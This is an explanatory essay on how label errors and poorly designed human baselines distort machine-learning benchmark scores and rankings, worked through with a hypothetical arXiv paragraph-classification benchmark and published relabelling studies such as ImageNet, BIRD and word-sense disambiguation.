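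Text datasets rarely have that many judges. GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled by emotion, has about 3.4 annotators per item. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimated an irreducible error of 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method.

Such a range can reverse the conclusion about a model. Depending on the method, the estimated share of one classifier's error that was irreducible ranged from 0.38 to 1.03. At 0.38, better models could remove most of the error, while 1.03 is impossible because it would mean that the classifier had already beaten the best possible system. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the error was irreducible, and it holds only for the same kind of annotators, instructions, context and set of labels.

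Even a reliable estimate limits only the expected score. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), which uses data with exactly known probabilities, points out that a system can exceed the best expected accuracy by chance when each test item has only one sampled label. If the best expected accuracy is 0.91, luck could add about 2.5 percentage points on a test of 500 items, but less than 0.1 points on the 2.1 million arXiv paragraphs.

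When labels are harvested from existing text, repeated texts can sometimes replace human judges. If many authors state the same result, the headings they give it are judgements from the same process that produced the benchmark. Where those headings disagree, any system must get some of the examples wrong, and the rate of these forced errors estimates the irreducible error for those statements. The estimate requires counts from the original papers, and it covers only statements that many authors repeat, which are probably shorter and more standard than the rest.

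## Measuring people on a sample

Researchers can add a human baseline to a benchmark after its release by testing people on a small part of the test set. Nangia and Bowman (2019) did this in *Human vs. Muppet* for GLUE, a set of nine tests of English understanding. They drew up to 500 items from each test, had five people answer each item, and scored the majority answers as they would a model's. For 300 arXiv paragraphs, the same design takes 1,500 readings, or five hours of work for each of five readers at a minute per reading.

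Making the comparison fair is harder. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) used a checklist to review the design, execution and reporting of 115 published human baselines. It concluded that current methods are too loose and too poorly documented to measure differences between people and models reliably. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, lists typical failings from that review: samples that are small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, different test items for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

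### Choosing the people

Whom to test depends on what the comparison is meant to show. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, want to compare AI systems with people in general, so they recommend a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. According to *VISTA* (2026), the organizers of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, tested 486 members of the public, with ten people per game. They kept a game only if at least two people completed every level, so the human scores come only from games that people have finished.

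Claims about professional work need a human baseline measured on professionals. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, researchers recruited people with a doctorate in a field such as molecular biology, or equivalent industry experience. They also required at least one year of molecular biology or cloning experience and two years of Python programming, and checked résumés.

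The choice of which people to test can change how close a model seems to human performance. One GLUE task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, Nangia and Bowman's online workers scored 66.4, while linguistics doctoral students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. The best model at the time scored 65.4, one point below the online workers but about six below the doctoral students.

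People who read research papers in the relevant fields are the natural choice for the arXiv statements. arXiv covers physics and computer science as well as mathematics, so a random sample of paragraphs needs several kinds of specialist. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of experiments, matched each expert to questions from a suitable subfield. A lay group would be cheaper, but its scores would measure how well people can do the task without specialist knowledge. If people with no training in mathematics scored nearly as well as mathematicians, phrases such as "we thank" and "suppose that" would be enough for most of the task.

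The readers should not also adjudicate the labels, because they would then be scored partly on their agreement with themselves. *SciPredict* recruited its human test-takers separately from the experts who built the benchmark.

### Drawing the sample and showing the text

The sample should be random, and the model should be scored on the same items. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found that on almost all ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, systems answered the full test set and people answered only part of it, in one case 3%. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate, but it may be unusually easy or hard by chance. Scoring people and the model on the same items removes that difference.

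A random sample of 300 arXiv paragraphs would contain about 117 labelled *proposition* and probably none labelled *keywords*. It could therefore be used to estimate human micro F1, but estimating macro F1 would require extra paragraphs from the small classes.

People should also get exactly the model's input, which for the arXiv statements is the stripped version of the first paragraph. When Khodak and colleagues asked five people to pick the sarcastic comment from each of 100 pairs, the people saw the whole conversation, while the simple classifiers in the comparison used only the two comments. On average, a person was right 81.6% of the time and the best classifier 75.8%, but some of that lead may come from the extra context.

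Showing people the typeset paragraph could also be useful. A model trains on millions of stripped paragraphs, whereas a mathematician has never read one, so a low human score might only reflect difficulty decoding the text. Testing a separate group on the typeset version would show how much stripping lowers scores, and testing a third group on the whole page would show how much the missing context helps. Separate groups are better than showing one group more each time, because people may improve just by considering a paragraph twice. Only the group with the stripped text has the same input as the model.

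### Training, time and tools

Before the test, readers need the written criteria for each class and some practice with feedback. Nangia and Bowman gave each worker short instructions and 20 practice items per test, and dropped anyone who got fewer than 65% right. If the practice answers are labels harvested from authors' headings, this filter favours people who are good at guessing headings. An auditor should therefore use practice paragraphs with adjudicated labels, taken from outside the test sample.

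Hurried or poorly paid readers make a model look better. People earned only $3.60 an hour on one SuperGLUE reading task, which Declerck and colleagues suggest could partly explain why systems did so much better there. *ABC-Bench* participants received $200 for each completed task and had up to five hours for it. For *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing experiments, researchers paid each of 24 experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. This reading is a small equivalent of a model's training. Labelling one paragraph takes much less time than these tasks, and a short pilot would show how long readers need.

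Participants in the arXiv task must not use search engines, because they could find the paper and copy its heading. They must not use chatbots either if the aim is to measure people alone. *ABC-Bench* enforced its ban on AI help by reviewing screenshots of participants' work and comparing their submissions with answers from AI models.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models build AI agents for businesses. For its human baseline, two people attempted each of seven tasks, with a flexible limit of four hours. They could use the coding assistant Claude Code, so their scores show what people achieve with AI.

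Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that contests between people and models steer developers towards replacing workers, and that researchers should measure how well people and AI perform together. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* that also questions whether matching or replacing people is the right measure of progress.

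This objection is to the goal of beating people, and the human baseline is still useful. Kulveit and colleagues would keep standalone tests for quick screening, and the study they propose includes people working alone as one of its four conditions. Without that condition, nobody could tell how much the AI had helped. Similarly, an archive that wanted editors to label paragraphs with help from a model's suggestions would need to know how well the editors label them unaided.

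### One reader or five

The average score of individual readers estimates how well one qualified person does, while the score of their majority answer estimates how well a small panel can do. The majority score is usually higher because one person's mistake rarely decides the vote. In Khodak and colleagues' test, the majority of five readers was right on 92.0% of the pairs, ten points above the average person. On pairs from a politics forum, the majority scored 85.0% and the average person 83.0%.

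The difference between these gains shows how often people made the same mistakes. If five people are each right 81.6% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority answer will be right about 95% of the time. If they are each right 83.0% of the time, it will be right about 96% of the time. The general result came close to the expected figure, but the politics result fell 11 points short, so several people probably misjudged the same comments.

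*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports an extreme case from Squoosh, a company that develops AI tools for evaluating web pages. Fifteen experts looked at pairs of page designs and predicted which had won more customers in a live trial. They agreed with one another moderately well (kappa 0.53), but their predictions were no better than chance. Dooskin estimates that the 15 experts provided only as much evidence as about two independent ones. Pooling predictions cannot remove an error that everyone makes, and the experts' agreement would have given a false impression of skill.

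Some researchers use the best human attempt instead, as in *TasteVal*, where at least two experts tried each task. This choice affected the results in *AppSci-Bench*, where the average of the two human attempts beat the AI agent's average on four of the seven tasks and the better attempt beat it on six. The second comparison favours people because it compares the better of two human attempts with the agent's average. However, that average covered only successful runs, which favours the agent in both comparisons.

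The best human score also tends to rise as more people take part. Burnell and colleagues avoid relying on it because its uncertainty is hard to quantify. They instead report the percentage of people that a system outperforms, which requires testing many more than two people. On one *AppSci-Bench* task, the agent scored 0.64 and the human scores were 0.45 and 0.74. Two human scores give little evidence of where the agent would rank among people in general.

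For the arXiv statements, the average individual's score is the fairest comparison with a single model, and the majority answer's score is worth reporting beside it. With 13 classes, five readers can split two, two and one, so the auditor must choose a tie rule in advance. Nangia and Bowman broke ties on one GLUE test by taking the label more common in the dataset. A sixth reader is a better tie-breaker for the arXiv statements, because Nangia and Bowman's rule would often choose *proposition* and credit people with knowing the class sizes.

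The human and model scoring must also match. If the model's result is a micro F1, the human result should be too. SuperGLUE's human scores average individual scores for one task and use majority votes for most others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for a justification if the summary statistic for the human results is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model. It also asks for a description of any differences between the human and model tests. Declerck and colleagues recommend releasing every person's answers, which would let others recalculate the baseline with a different method.

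The confidence interval should cover the choice of readers as well as the choice of paragraphs. With 300 paragraphs and a score near 0.80, the choice of paragraphs gives a standard error of about 2.3 points. If mathematicians' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the choice of five readers gives another standard error of 5/√5, or about 2.2 points. The combined 95% interval is about ±6 points. Adding paragraphs would reduce only the first error, so it may be better to recruit more readers.

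### Habits that people have not learned

Harvested labels reflect the source's labeling habits, which the model has learned but people who have read only the criteria have not. These people can therefore score below the model on the dataset's labels even if they classify the texts better.

Nangia and Bowman met a similar problem in a GLUE test that asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. They had no access to the material used to create the dataset, and couldn't write short instructions that matched its labels. Their workers reached an F1 of 59.5, compared with 72.1 for BERT, which had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs. The result depended heavily on how many of those labels the model had seen:

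| | Labelled examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 59.5 |
| BERT | 1,000 | 55.8 |
| BERT | 5,000 | 61.0 |
| BERT | 364,000 | 72.1 |

On the items where all five people agreed, BERT's lead shrank from 12.6 points to 3.9. This is consistent with unclear label rules having lowered people's scores, but it does not show that the labels were wrong. BERT may have learned a subtle but reasonable definition that nobody had explained to the workers.

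A model with fewer examples may not gain this advantage. On the 4,484 tweets that Oprea and Magdy collected, the best existing sarcasm model reached an F1 of 0.364, well below the annotators' 0.616. A model trained on the arXiv benchmark can learn what authors do from far more examples, since the benchmark has more than eight million training paragraphs.

### Scoring people and the model twice

Scoring both against two sets of labels exposes the problem. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

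A team draws 300 arXiv test paragraphs at random. Five mathematicians label each paragraph without its heading, and the team takes their majority answer. A separate panel, working with the full papers and written criteria, then decides on a final label for each paragraph. It finds that 255 of the authors' labels are right and 45 are wrong.

| | Right on the 255 correctly labelled | Same wrong label as the author on the 45 | Right on the 45 | Score on authors' labels | Score on adjudicated labels |
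|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 236 | 4 | 38 | 240/300 = 0.80 | 274/300 = 0.91 |
| Model | 239 | 34 | 8 | 273/300 = 0.91 | 247/300 = 0.82 |

The interval for the people's score on the authors' labels is:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 300) = 0.045

The people's score is between about 0.755 and 0.845, well below the model's 0.91, but this range accounts only for the choice of paragraphs. Someone who saw only this comparison might claim that the model is "superhuman" at classifying scientific statements.

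The model matched 33 more of the original labels than the people did, but 30 of those extra matches were on mislabelled paragraphs, so it led by only 3 on the correctly labelled ones. Against the adjudicated labels, the people led by 27 paragraphs, or 9 points.

Because both answered the same paragraphs, the uncertainty of that lead depends on how often exactly one of them was right. Suppose only the people were right on 42 paragraphs and only the model on 15:

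standard error of the difference = √(42 + 15 − 27² / 300) / 300 = 0.025

The 95% interval for the people's lead is then about 4 to 14 points, so the lead is probably not due to the chance selection of paragraphs.

The model's score of 0.91 still supports the narrower claim that it predicts authors' headings better than these mathematicians do. That ability could be useful for restoring headings lost in a file conversion. The adjudicated comparison is also biased, because only the people studied the panel's criteria. Retraining the model on labels that follow those criteria could close the gap, much as retraining on corrected labels improved the tobacco-page classifiers.

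### What a gap between people and models means

Even with correct labels, a score may not reflect the same ability in people and models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, argue that researchers calibrate psychological and educational tests on a particular human population, so a model's score on such a test need not have the same meaning. They ask for evidence of measurement invariance:

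F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X stands for the answers, ξ for the level of the trait and g for the group. The condition means that people and models with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers. It can fail on personality questionnaires, which include pairs of questions worded in opposite directions, so a model that gives the same answer to every question can score near the human average without having anything like an average personality.

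This is a strong objection to the claim that a model with a human-level score understands mathematics as a mathematician does. It does not affect the result that a model correctly labelled 82% of certain paragraphs and five mathematicians together correctly labelled 91%. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but warn that a gap between people and models on one task may not carry over to another. The arXiv baseline would therefore apply only to this task and this kind of input, and someone would have to measure people again for a different task or kind of input.

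A model can also score higher than human experts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Romero and colleagues report that experts average about 70% while leading models score 85% to 88%. An arXiv model could score 0.95 on the adjudicated labels when mathematicians score 0.91. The panel can recognize such a result because it sees the full papers, while the mathematicians see only single paragraphs.

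When a model scores higher than people, their answers help to check whether the lead is real. The most informative paragraphs are those where the model matches the dataset's label and most readers do not. A panel can reread these paragraphs to determine whether the label is right and the model did better than the readers, or the label is wrong and the model copied the error. In the invented example, the panel might reject the label in 31 of 45 such paragraphs.

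## Correcting the test set and checking a state-of-the-art claim

A state-of-the-art claim compares models, so label errors can invalidate it only if they affect some models more than others. If they lowered every score by the same amount, the best model would still come first.

### What a larger test set can't fix

Chance has almost no influence on a score from the arXiv statements. For a score of 0.91 on 2.1 million test paragraphs:

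standard error = √(0.91 × 0.09 / 2,100,000) = 0.0002

The standard error is 0.02 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 0.04 points to each side. A new model's lead of 0.1 points would easily pass an ordinary significance test.

Label errors do not average out in this way. If 10% of the labels are wrong, they can raise or lower a score by up to 10 points, whether the test set has two thousand items or two million. A larger set only measures the distorted score more precisely. At that error rate, a model could gain a 0.1-point lead by matching one more of every hundred wrong labels. The significance test would show that the model matches more labels, but not whether the extra matches are correct.

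### When errors leave the ranking intact

Random errors that have nothing to do with the text or the models lower the scores but keep their order. For two classes, where each label has the same probability ρ of being wrong, *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives this relation:

true error rate = (measured error rate − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ)

If ρ is 10%, a measured error rate of 18% corresponds to a true rate of 10%, and 20% corresponds to 12.5%. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the model with the lower measured error rate also has the lower true one, but the measured gap between models is smaller than the true gap. With 13 classes and 10% uniform label errors, a true lead of 2 points becomes a measured lead of 1.8.

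Label errors concentrated in some classes can change the order of the models, even when no model has learned to reproduce the errors. Suppose an archive holds equal numbers of letters and résumés, with 30% of the letters misfiled under *form* and every résumé filed correctly. One model recognizes 95% of the letters and 85% of the résumés, and another does the reverse. Both are right 90% of the time, but the model that is better at letters scores about 1.5 points lower against the archive's labels.

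Copied errors can change the order much more.

### A worse model with a higher score

In this invented case, 10% of the labels are wrong. Model A is better on the correctly labelled items, but model B has learned most of the labelling errors.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled items answered correctly | 90% | 88% |
| Wrong labels copied | 20% | 80% |
| Points from correctly labelled items | 81.0 | 79.2 |
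| Points from copied errors | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Measured accuracy | 83.0% | 87.2% |
| Possible true accuracy | 81.0–89.0% | 79.2–81.2% |

The last row depends on how many of the mislabelled items each model answers correctly. Model B reproduces 80% of the label errors, so it can be right on at most 20% of these items, while Model A can be right on up to 80%. Although Model B leads by 4.2 points on the test set, it could be the better model only if Model A got fewer than 2% of the mislabelled items right.

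How much extra copying it takes to hide a better model depends on the error rate. If one model is 2 points better on the correctly labelled items, the other draws level when its copying rate is higher by this amount:

extra copying = (1 − error rate) × 2 points / error rate

| Wrong labels in the test set | Extra copying that cancels a 2-point lead |
|---|---|
| 1% | Impossible (more than 100 points) |
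| 3% | 65 points |
| 5% | 38 points |
| 10% | 18 points |
| 20% | 8 points |

Differences of this size do occur. The two tobacco-page classifiers whose copied errors Larson and Leach counted differed by 19 points.

### Rankings before and after correction

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag suspect labels in ten widely used test sets, then had five online workers check each flagged item. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. When they corrected or removed the errors in ImageNet, the ranking of 34 published models hardly changed.

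The models' ranking changed drastically on the photographs where the workers had agreed on a different label, which made up 2.9% of the set. NASNet fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Part of this reversal comes from the scoring, because a prediction that matches the old label can't also match the new one. The selection of photographs may also have contributed, since they were flagged using predictions from ResNet-50, a design that was also among the models compared and rose from 20th to 2nd. Even so, NASNet reproduced more of the wrong labels than any other model.

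Northcutt and colleagues then simulated noisier test sets by leaving out correctly labelled photographs. Once the mislabelled ones made up 9% of the set, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. The stable overall ranking also gives limited reassurance, because it reflects only errors that the software flagged. When experts checked a sample of unflagged photographs, they found problems with 16% of the labels.

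In BIRD, a benchmark with far more errors, correction rearranged most of the ranking. BIRD tests whether AI agents can turn a question in English into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, drew 100 of its 1,534 development questions at random and found that 48 needed correction. Usually the recorded query was wrong, but some questions were ambiguous or came with false background information. They ran 16 open-source agents on both versions:

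| Agent | Rank on original questions | Rank on corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81% after correction. The rank correlation between the agents' original and corrected rankings was 0.32, where 1 means identical and about 0 means unrelated. With only 16 agents, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7. Each of the 100 questions is also worth a percentage point, so agents with similar scores can swap places by chance. But the small sample of questions is unlikely to be the main cause of the low correlation, because with the original labels it ranked the agents much as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.85.

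Some of the movement came from agents repeating the annotators' errors. In five questions, the annotators had omitted the keyword `DISTINCT`, so their queries counted duplicates. CHESS's answers to all five were scored as wrong under the original key and right under the corrected one. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, made the same mistake as the annotators on two of the five, which had earned it two points under the original key. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 52% after the correction.

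Jin and colleagues changed some of the questions as well as the answers, so the agents did not always work from the same input. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, avoided this problem by keeping each system's answers fixed and changing only the labels. The task is to choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. They scored the same answers to 4,861 items against the original labels, a correction that other researchers had published in 2022, and their own correction of that version:

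| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |

A different system ranks first on each set of labels. SANDWiCH, which was built specifically for this task, leads on the original labels but trails GPT-5.5 by more than 10 points on the newest ones. The order of the three general-purpose language models is much less meaningful. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Fable 5 by 0.4 points on the newest labels, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 1.0.

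Annotators wrote the labels in BIRD and the word-sense data, so those two studies show how label errors can affect a ranking but not how harvesting produces errors. The evidence for harvested labels comes from NYT10, where correction reversed the order of pairs of models, and from the tobacco pages, where it shrank the leading model's advantage without removing it.

How much a correction changes a ranking depends on the gaps between the models' scores as well as the number of errors. The latest word-sense correction changed 4% of the labels, not much more than in ImageNet, but that was enough to reorder models within a point of one another. The accuracies of the 34 ImageNet models spanned more than 20 points.

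### Choosing a repair

If an audit finds many errors, the maintainers can repair the benchmark in several ways. Each repair changes the scores for reasons unrelated to progress in the models.

| Repair | Cost | Main bias | Comparison with older scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop doubtful items | One decision per item | Removes hard items and sometimes whole topics | Possible if the old models' answers survive |
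| Relabel the test set only | At least two judges per item | Penalizes models that learned the old labels | Possible with saved answers; scores may rise or fall |
| Add missing labels | Checking proposals or reading every text in full | Favours systems that proposed the additions | Precision can only rise, while recall often falls |
| Allow several answers | Judges must consider every class for each item | Makes guessing easier | Scores can only rise if the old label still counts |
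| Harvest for training, hand-label for testing | A few thousand hand labels | Models still learn the source's habits | None without rerunning the old models |

Dropping items is the easiest repair and often the most misleading. In *What the Window Does Not Contain*, Alam (2026) audited a benchmark of 470 questions about company financing documents, checking whether the passage shown to the models contained the evidence for each recorded answer. Models had answered 72% of the 36 flagged questions correctly, compared with 91% of the rest, so dropping the flagged questions raises scores by making the test easier. Dropping them also removes eight of the 60 tasks entirely, seven of which involve calculating ownership shares or payouts. For 17 of the 36, the passage contained every number needed, and the audit had flagged them only because their answers had to be calculated and so could not be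 quoted from the text.

Using a model's own mismatches with the labels to decide which labels are doubtful is circular. Dropping every arXiv paragraph where the 0.91 model's prediction differs from the label would give that model a perfect score.

Relabelling a random part of the test set avoids this. Two judges reading 3,000 arXiv paragraphs at a minute each would need 100 hours in total, plus time to settle disagreements. A score near 0.90 on those paragraphs would have a 95% interval of about ±1.1 points. That is much wider than the interval on the full set, but the score would estimate the right quantity.

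Correcting labels can still leave faults in the questions. When Jin and colleagues had people correct only the SQL queries, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.59 with the ranking after full correction. They attribute the difference to ambiguities and false information left in the questions. For the arXiv statements, the equivalent would be to correct the labels but still give models only a first paragraph too short to classify.

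The main way to correct a fact extraction benchmark is to add the missing labels, as Re-DocRED did. Models trained on the incomplete labels also had to be retrained. The arXiv statements don't need added labels as long as each paragraph has exactly one label.

However, some of those paragraphs, such as an abstract that opens with keywords, fit two labels. In the expert check of unflagged ImageNet photographs, more than half of the problems were pictures that fitted both the recorded label and another one. Accepting either answer scores models more fairly, but it needs a limit, because a test that accepted every plausible class would no longer distinguish good models from bad ones.

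Philippov and colleagues compared a related repair, grading word senses by broader groups, with random grouping. On the hardest items, the broader groups raised the three language models' accuracy by 19 to 22 points. Random groups of the same sizes raised it by only 9 to 10 points on average, so roughly half of the rise came from merging senses that the models confuse. Ginev and Miller's reduction from 50 classes to 13 could be tested the same way. If random merges raised the score nearly as much as theirs did, their choice of groups would explain little of the gain.

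For a very large benchmark, the best use of annotators' time is usually to label a separate test set by hand and keep the harvested labels for training, as the organizers of the hyperpartisan news competition did. Hand labels need checking too. *Beyond the Numbers* (Arzt and Hanbury, 2024) compares the harvested *New York Times* relations with TACRED, whose labels came from online workers. TACRED allows only one relation per sentence, so if a sentence gives a woman's home, work and husband, a system that chooses a correct relation other than the recorded one is marked wrong.

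Maintainers who change the labels should publish both the old and new versions and score every available model on each. If they publish only the new scores, readers can't tell whether a rise from 0.91 to 0.94 came from a better model or from the corrected labels.

### When a model writes the answer key

People would need years to relabel all 2.1 million test paragraphs. A language model could do it faster, but its mistakes would become the official answers. Models that make the same mistakes would gain points, as model B does in the invented case. Alam kept models out of the labelling for this reason.

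Language models from different companies share errors. On the hard word-sense items, graded by broader sense groups, the three models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.93 and with professional lexicographers at 0.81. In the phrase "negotiation text", all three models chose one sense of "negotiation" and all three lexicographers chose another. A second company's model is therefore not an independent check on the first. Yet *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluations with model judges treat the judges' output as the truth or apply only rough corrections.

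A model can also influence the answer key by selecting which labels people review. To find suspect word-sense labels, Philippov and colleagues ran eight versions of GPT-5.5 and sent an item to three lexicographers if at least six versions disagreed with its label. The lexicographers changed 211 of the 363 labels they reviewed. They could not correct errors that GPT-5.5 also made, because it would not have flagged those labels. GPT-5.5 was 0.1 points behind Claude Fable 5 before this correction and 0.4 points ahead after it.

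The researchers acknowledge that this selection favours language models. They also point out that Claude Fable 5, which was released after the selection, gained 3.3 points from the correction, compared with GPT-5.5's 3.8, and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the reviewed items. This is good evidence that the corrections do not merely reflect GPT-5.5's preferences, but language models as a group may still have an advantage. Ruling that out would require lexicographers to review a random sample of the unflagged items.

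The BIRD correction has a similar weakness. Experts made the final decisions, but they revised each item for up to three rounds to reach agreement with a reviewing agent based on OpenAI's o3 model. The corrections may therefore have favored agents that interpret questions as o3 does.

Alam used models more cautiously. Twelve model configurations answered every question, and when at least eleven agreed on an answer that contradicted the key, Alam reread the document. In all seven such cases, the question allowed both readings, so Alam removed it and changed no labels. Automatically adopting the models' answers would have hidden the ambiguity.

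Model labels are less risky in training data, because a test set labelled by people can show whether the model labels helped. Philippov and colleagues had language models relabel 226,036 training examples, which cost $155 with an open model and $866 with GPT-5.5. They then retrained three older systems without changing their design. All three scored several points higher on test sets that the language models had not relabelled.

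### Rereading only the disputed paragraphs

Checking whether a new model is really better takes much less work than repairing the benchmark. Where two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the correct label has no effect on the gap between them. Judges need to read only paragraphs on which the models differ:

true lead = share of items in dispute × (share of these the new model gets right − share the old model gets right)

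Suppose a new model scores 0.93 on the arXiv statements and gives a different answer from the 0.91 model on 10% of the test paragraphs. Judges read a random 500 of those 210,000 paragraphs without knowing the dataset's label or which model gave which answer. They find the new model right on 45%, the old model right on 40% and neither right on 15%. The estimated lead is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 points, instead of the reported 2 points. Its 95% interval extends about 0.8 points to each side, so the judges have not established that the new model is better.

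With a sample of 500 paragraphs from the whole test set, the interval would extend about 2.6 points to each side, because the two models would disagree on only about 50 of them. The shortcut measures only the gap between the models. Estimating either model's accuracy requires a sample that includes paragraphs on which they agree.

### Reporting the 0.91

An accurate report of the arXiv result could read as follows:

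A BiLSTM encoder-decoder predicted which of 13 groups of headings each author had used for 2.1 million first paragraphs from arXiv papers. Its prediction matched the author's heading 91% of the time, compared with 39% for always choosing the most common group. The labels come from LaTeX markup and section headings, and nobody has checked them against written criteria. The label error rate and human performance on this task are unknown.

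This assumes that the score is a micro F1, as the guessing baseline suggests. The result supports the claims that the model predicts authors' headings well on unseen paragraphs from the same archive and that it does so better than the hierarchical attention network, which scored 0.89. Sampling error is far too small to explain the 2-point gap between the two models.

The result does not support the claims that the model classifies 91% of scientific statements correctly, that it performs at a human level, or that the task is nearly solved. It also does not show that the BiLSTM is better than the attention network at recognizing what a paragraph does. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the two could be equally accurate. For example, the BiLSTM might reproduce 60% of the wrong labels and the attention network 50%, with each predicting the correct label for the rest.

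Arzt and Hanbury criticize leaderboards for ranking systems by overall F1 alone, which hides how well they do on small classes. In the version of the *New York Times* data they examined, nearly half of the examples with a relation belong to one type, while six of the 24 types have fewer than 50 examples each and one has a single example. They also recommend that dataset makers document where the labels came from, how much annotators agreed and what might have introduced noise.

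For the arXiv result, these figures should accompany the score:

| Figure | Current value |
|---|---|
| Score for always choosing the most common class | 0.39 |
| 95% interval from sampling alone | ±0.04 points |
| Same type of model on the original 50 classes | 0.67 |
| Same type of model without formulas | 0.90 |
| Precision and recall for each class | Recall shown in a chart (0.98 for *proposition*) |
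| Label error rate | Not measured |
| Share of wrong labels the model copies | Not measured |
| Identical paragraphs with different labels | Not counted |
| Human baseline | Not measured |

The entries marked "not measured" belong in the report because a reader might otherwise assume the missing values are favourable. Some would need little work to fill in. Estimating the label error rate from 400 random paragraphs, for example, would take two judges about 13 hours in total.
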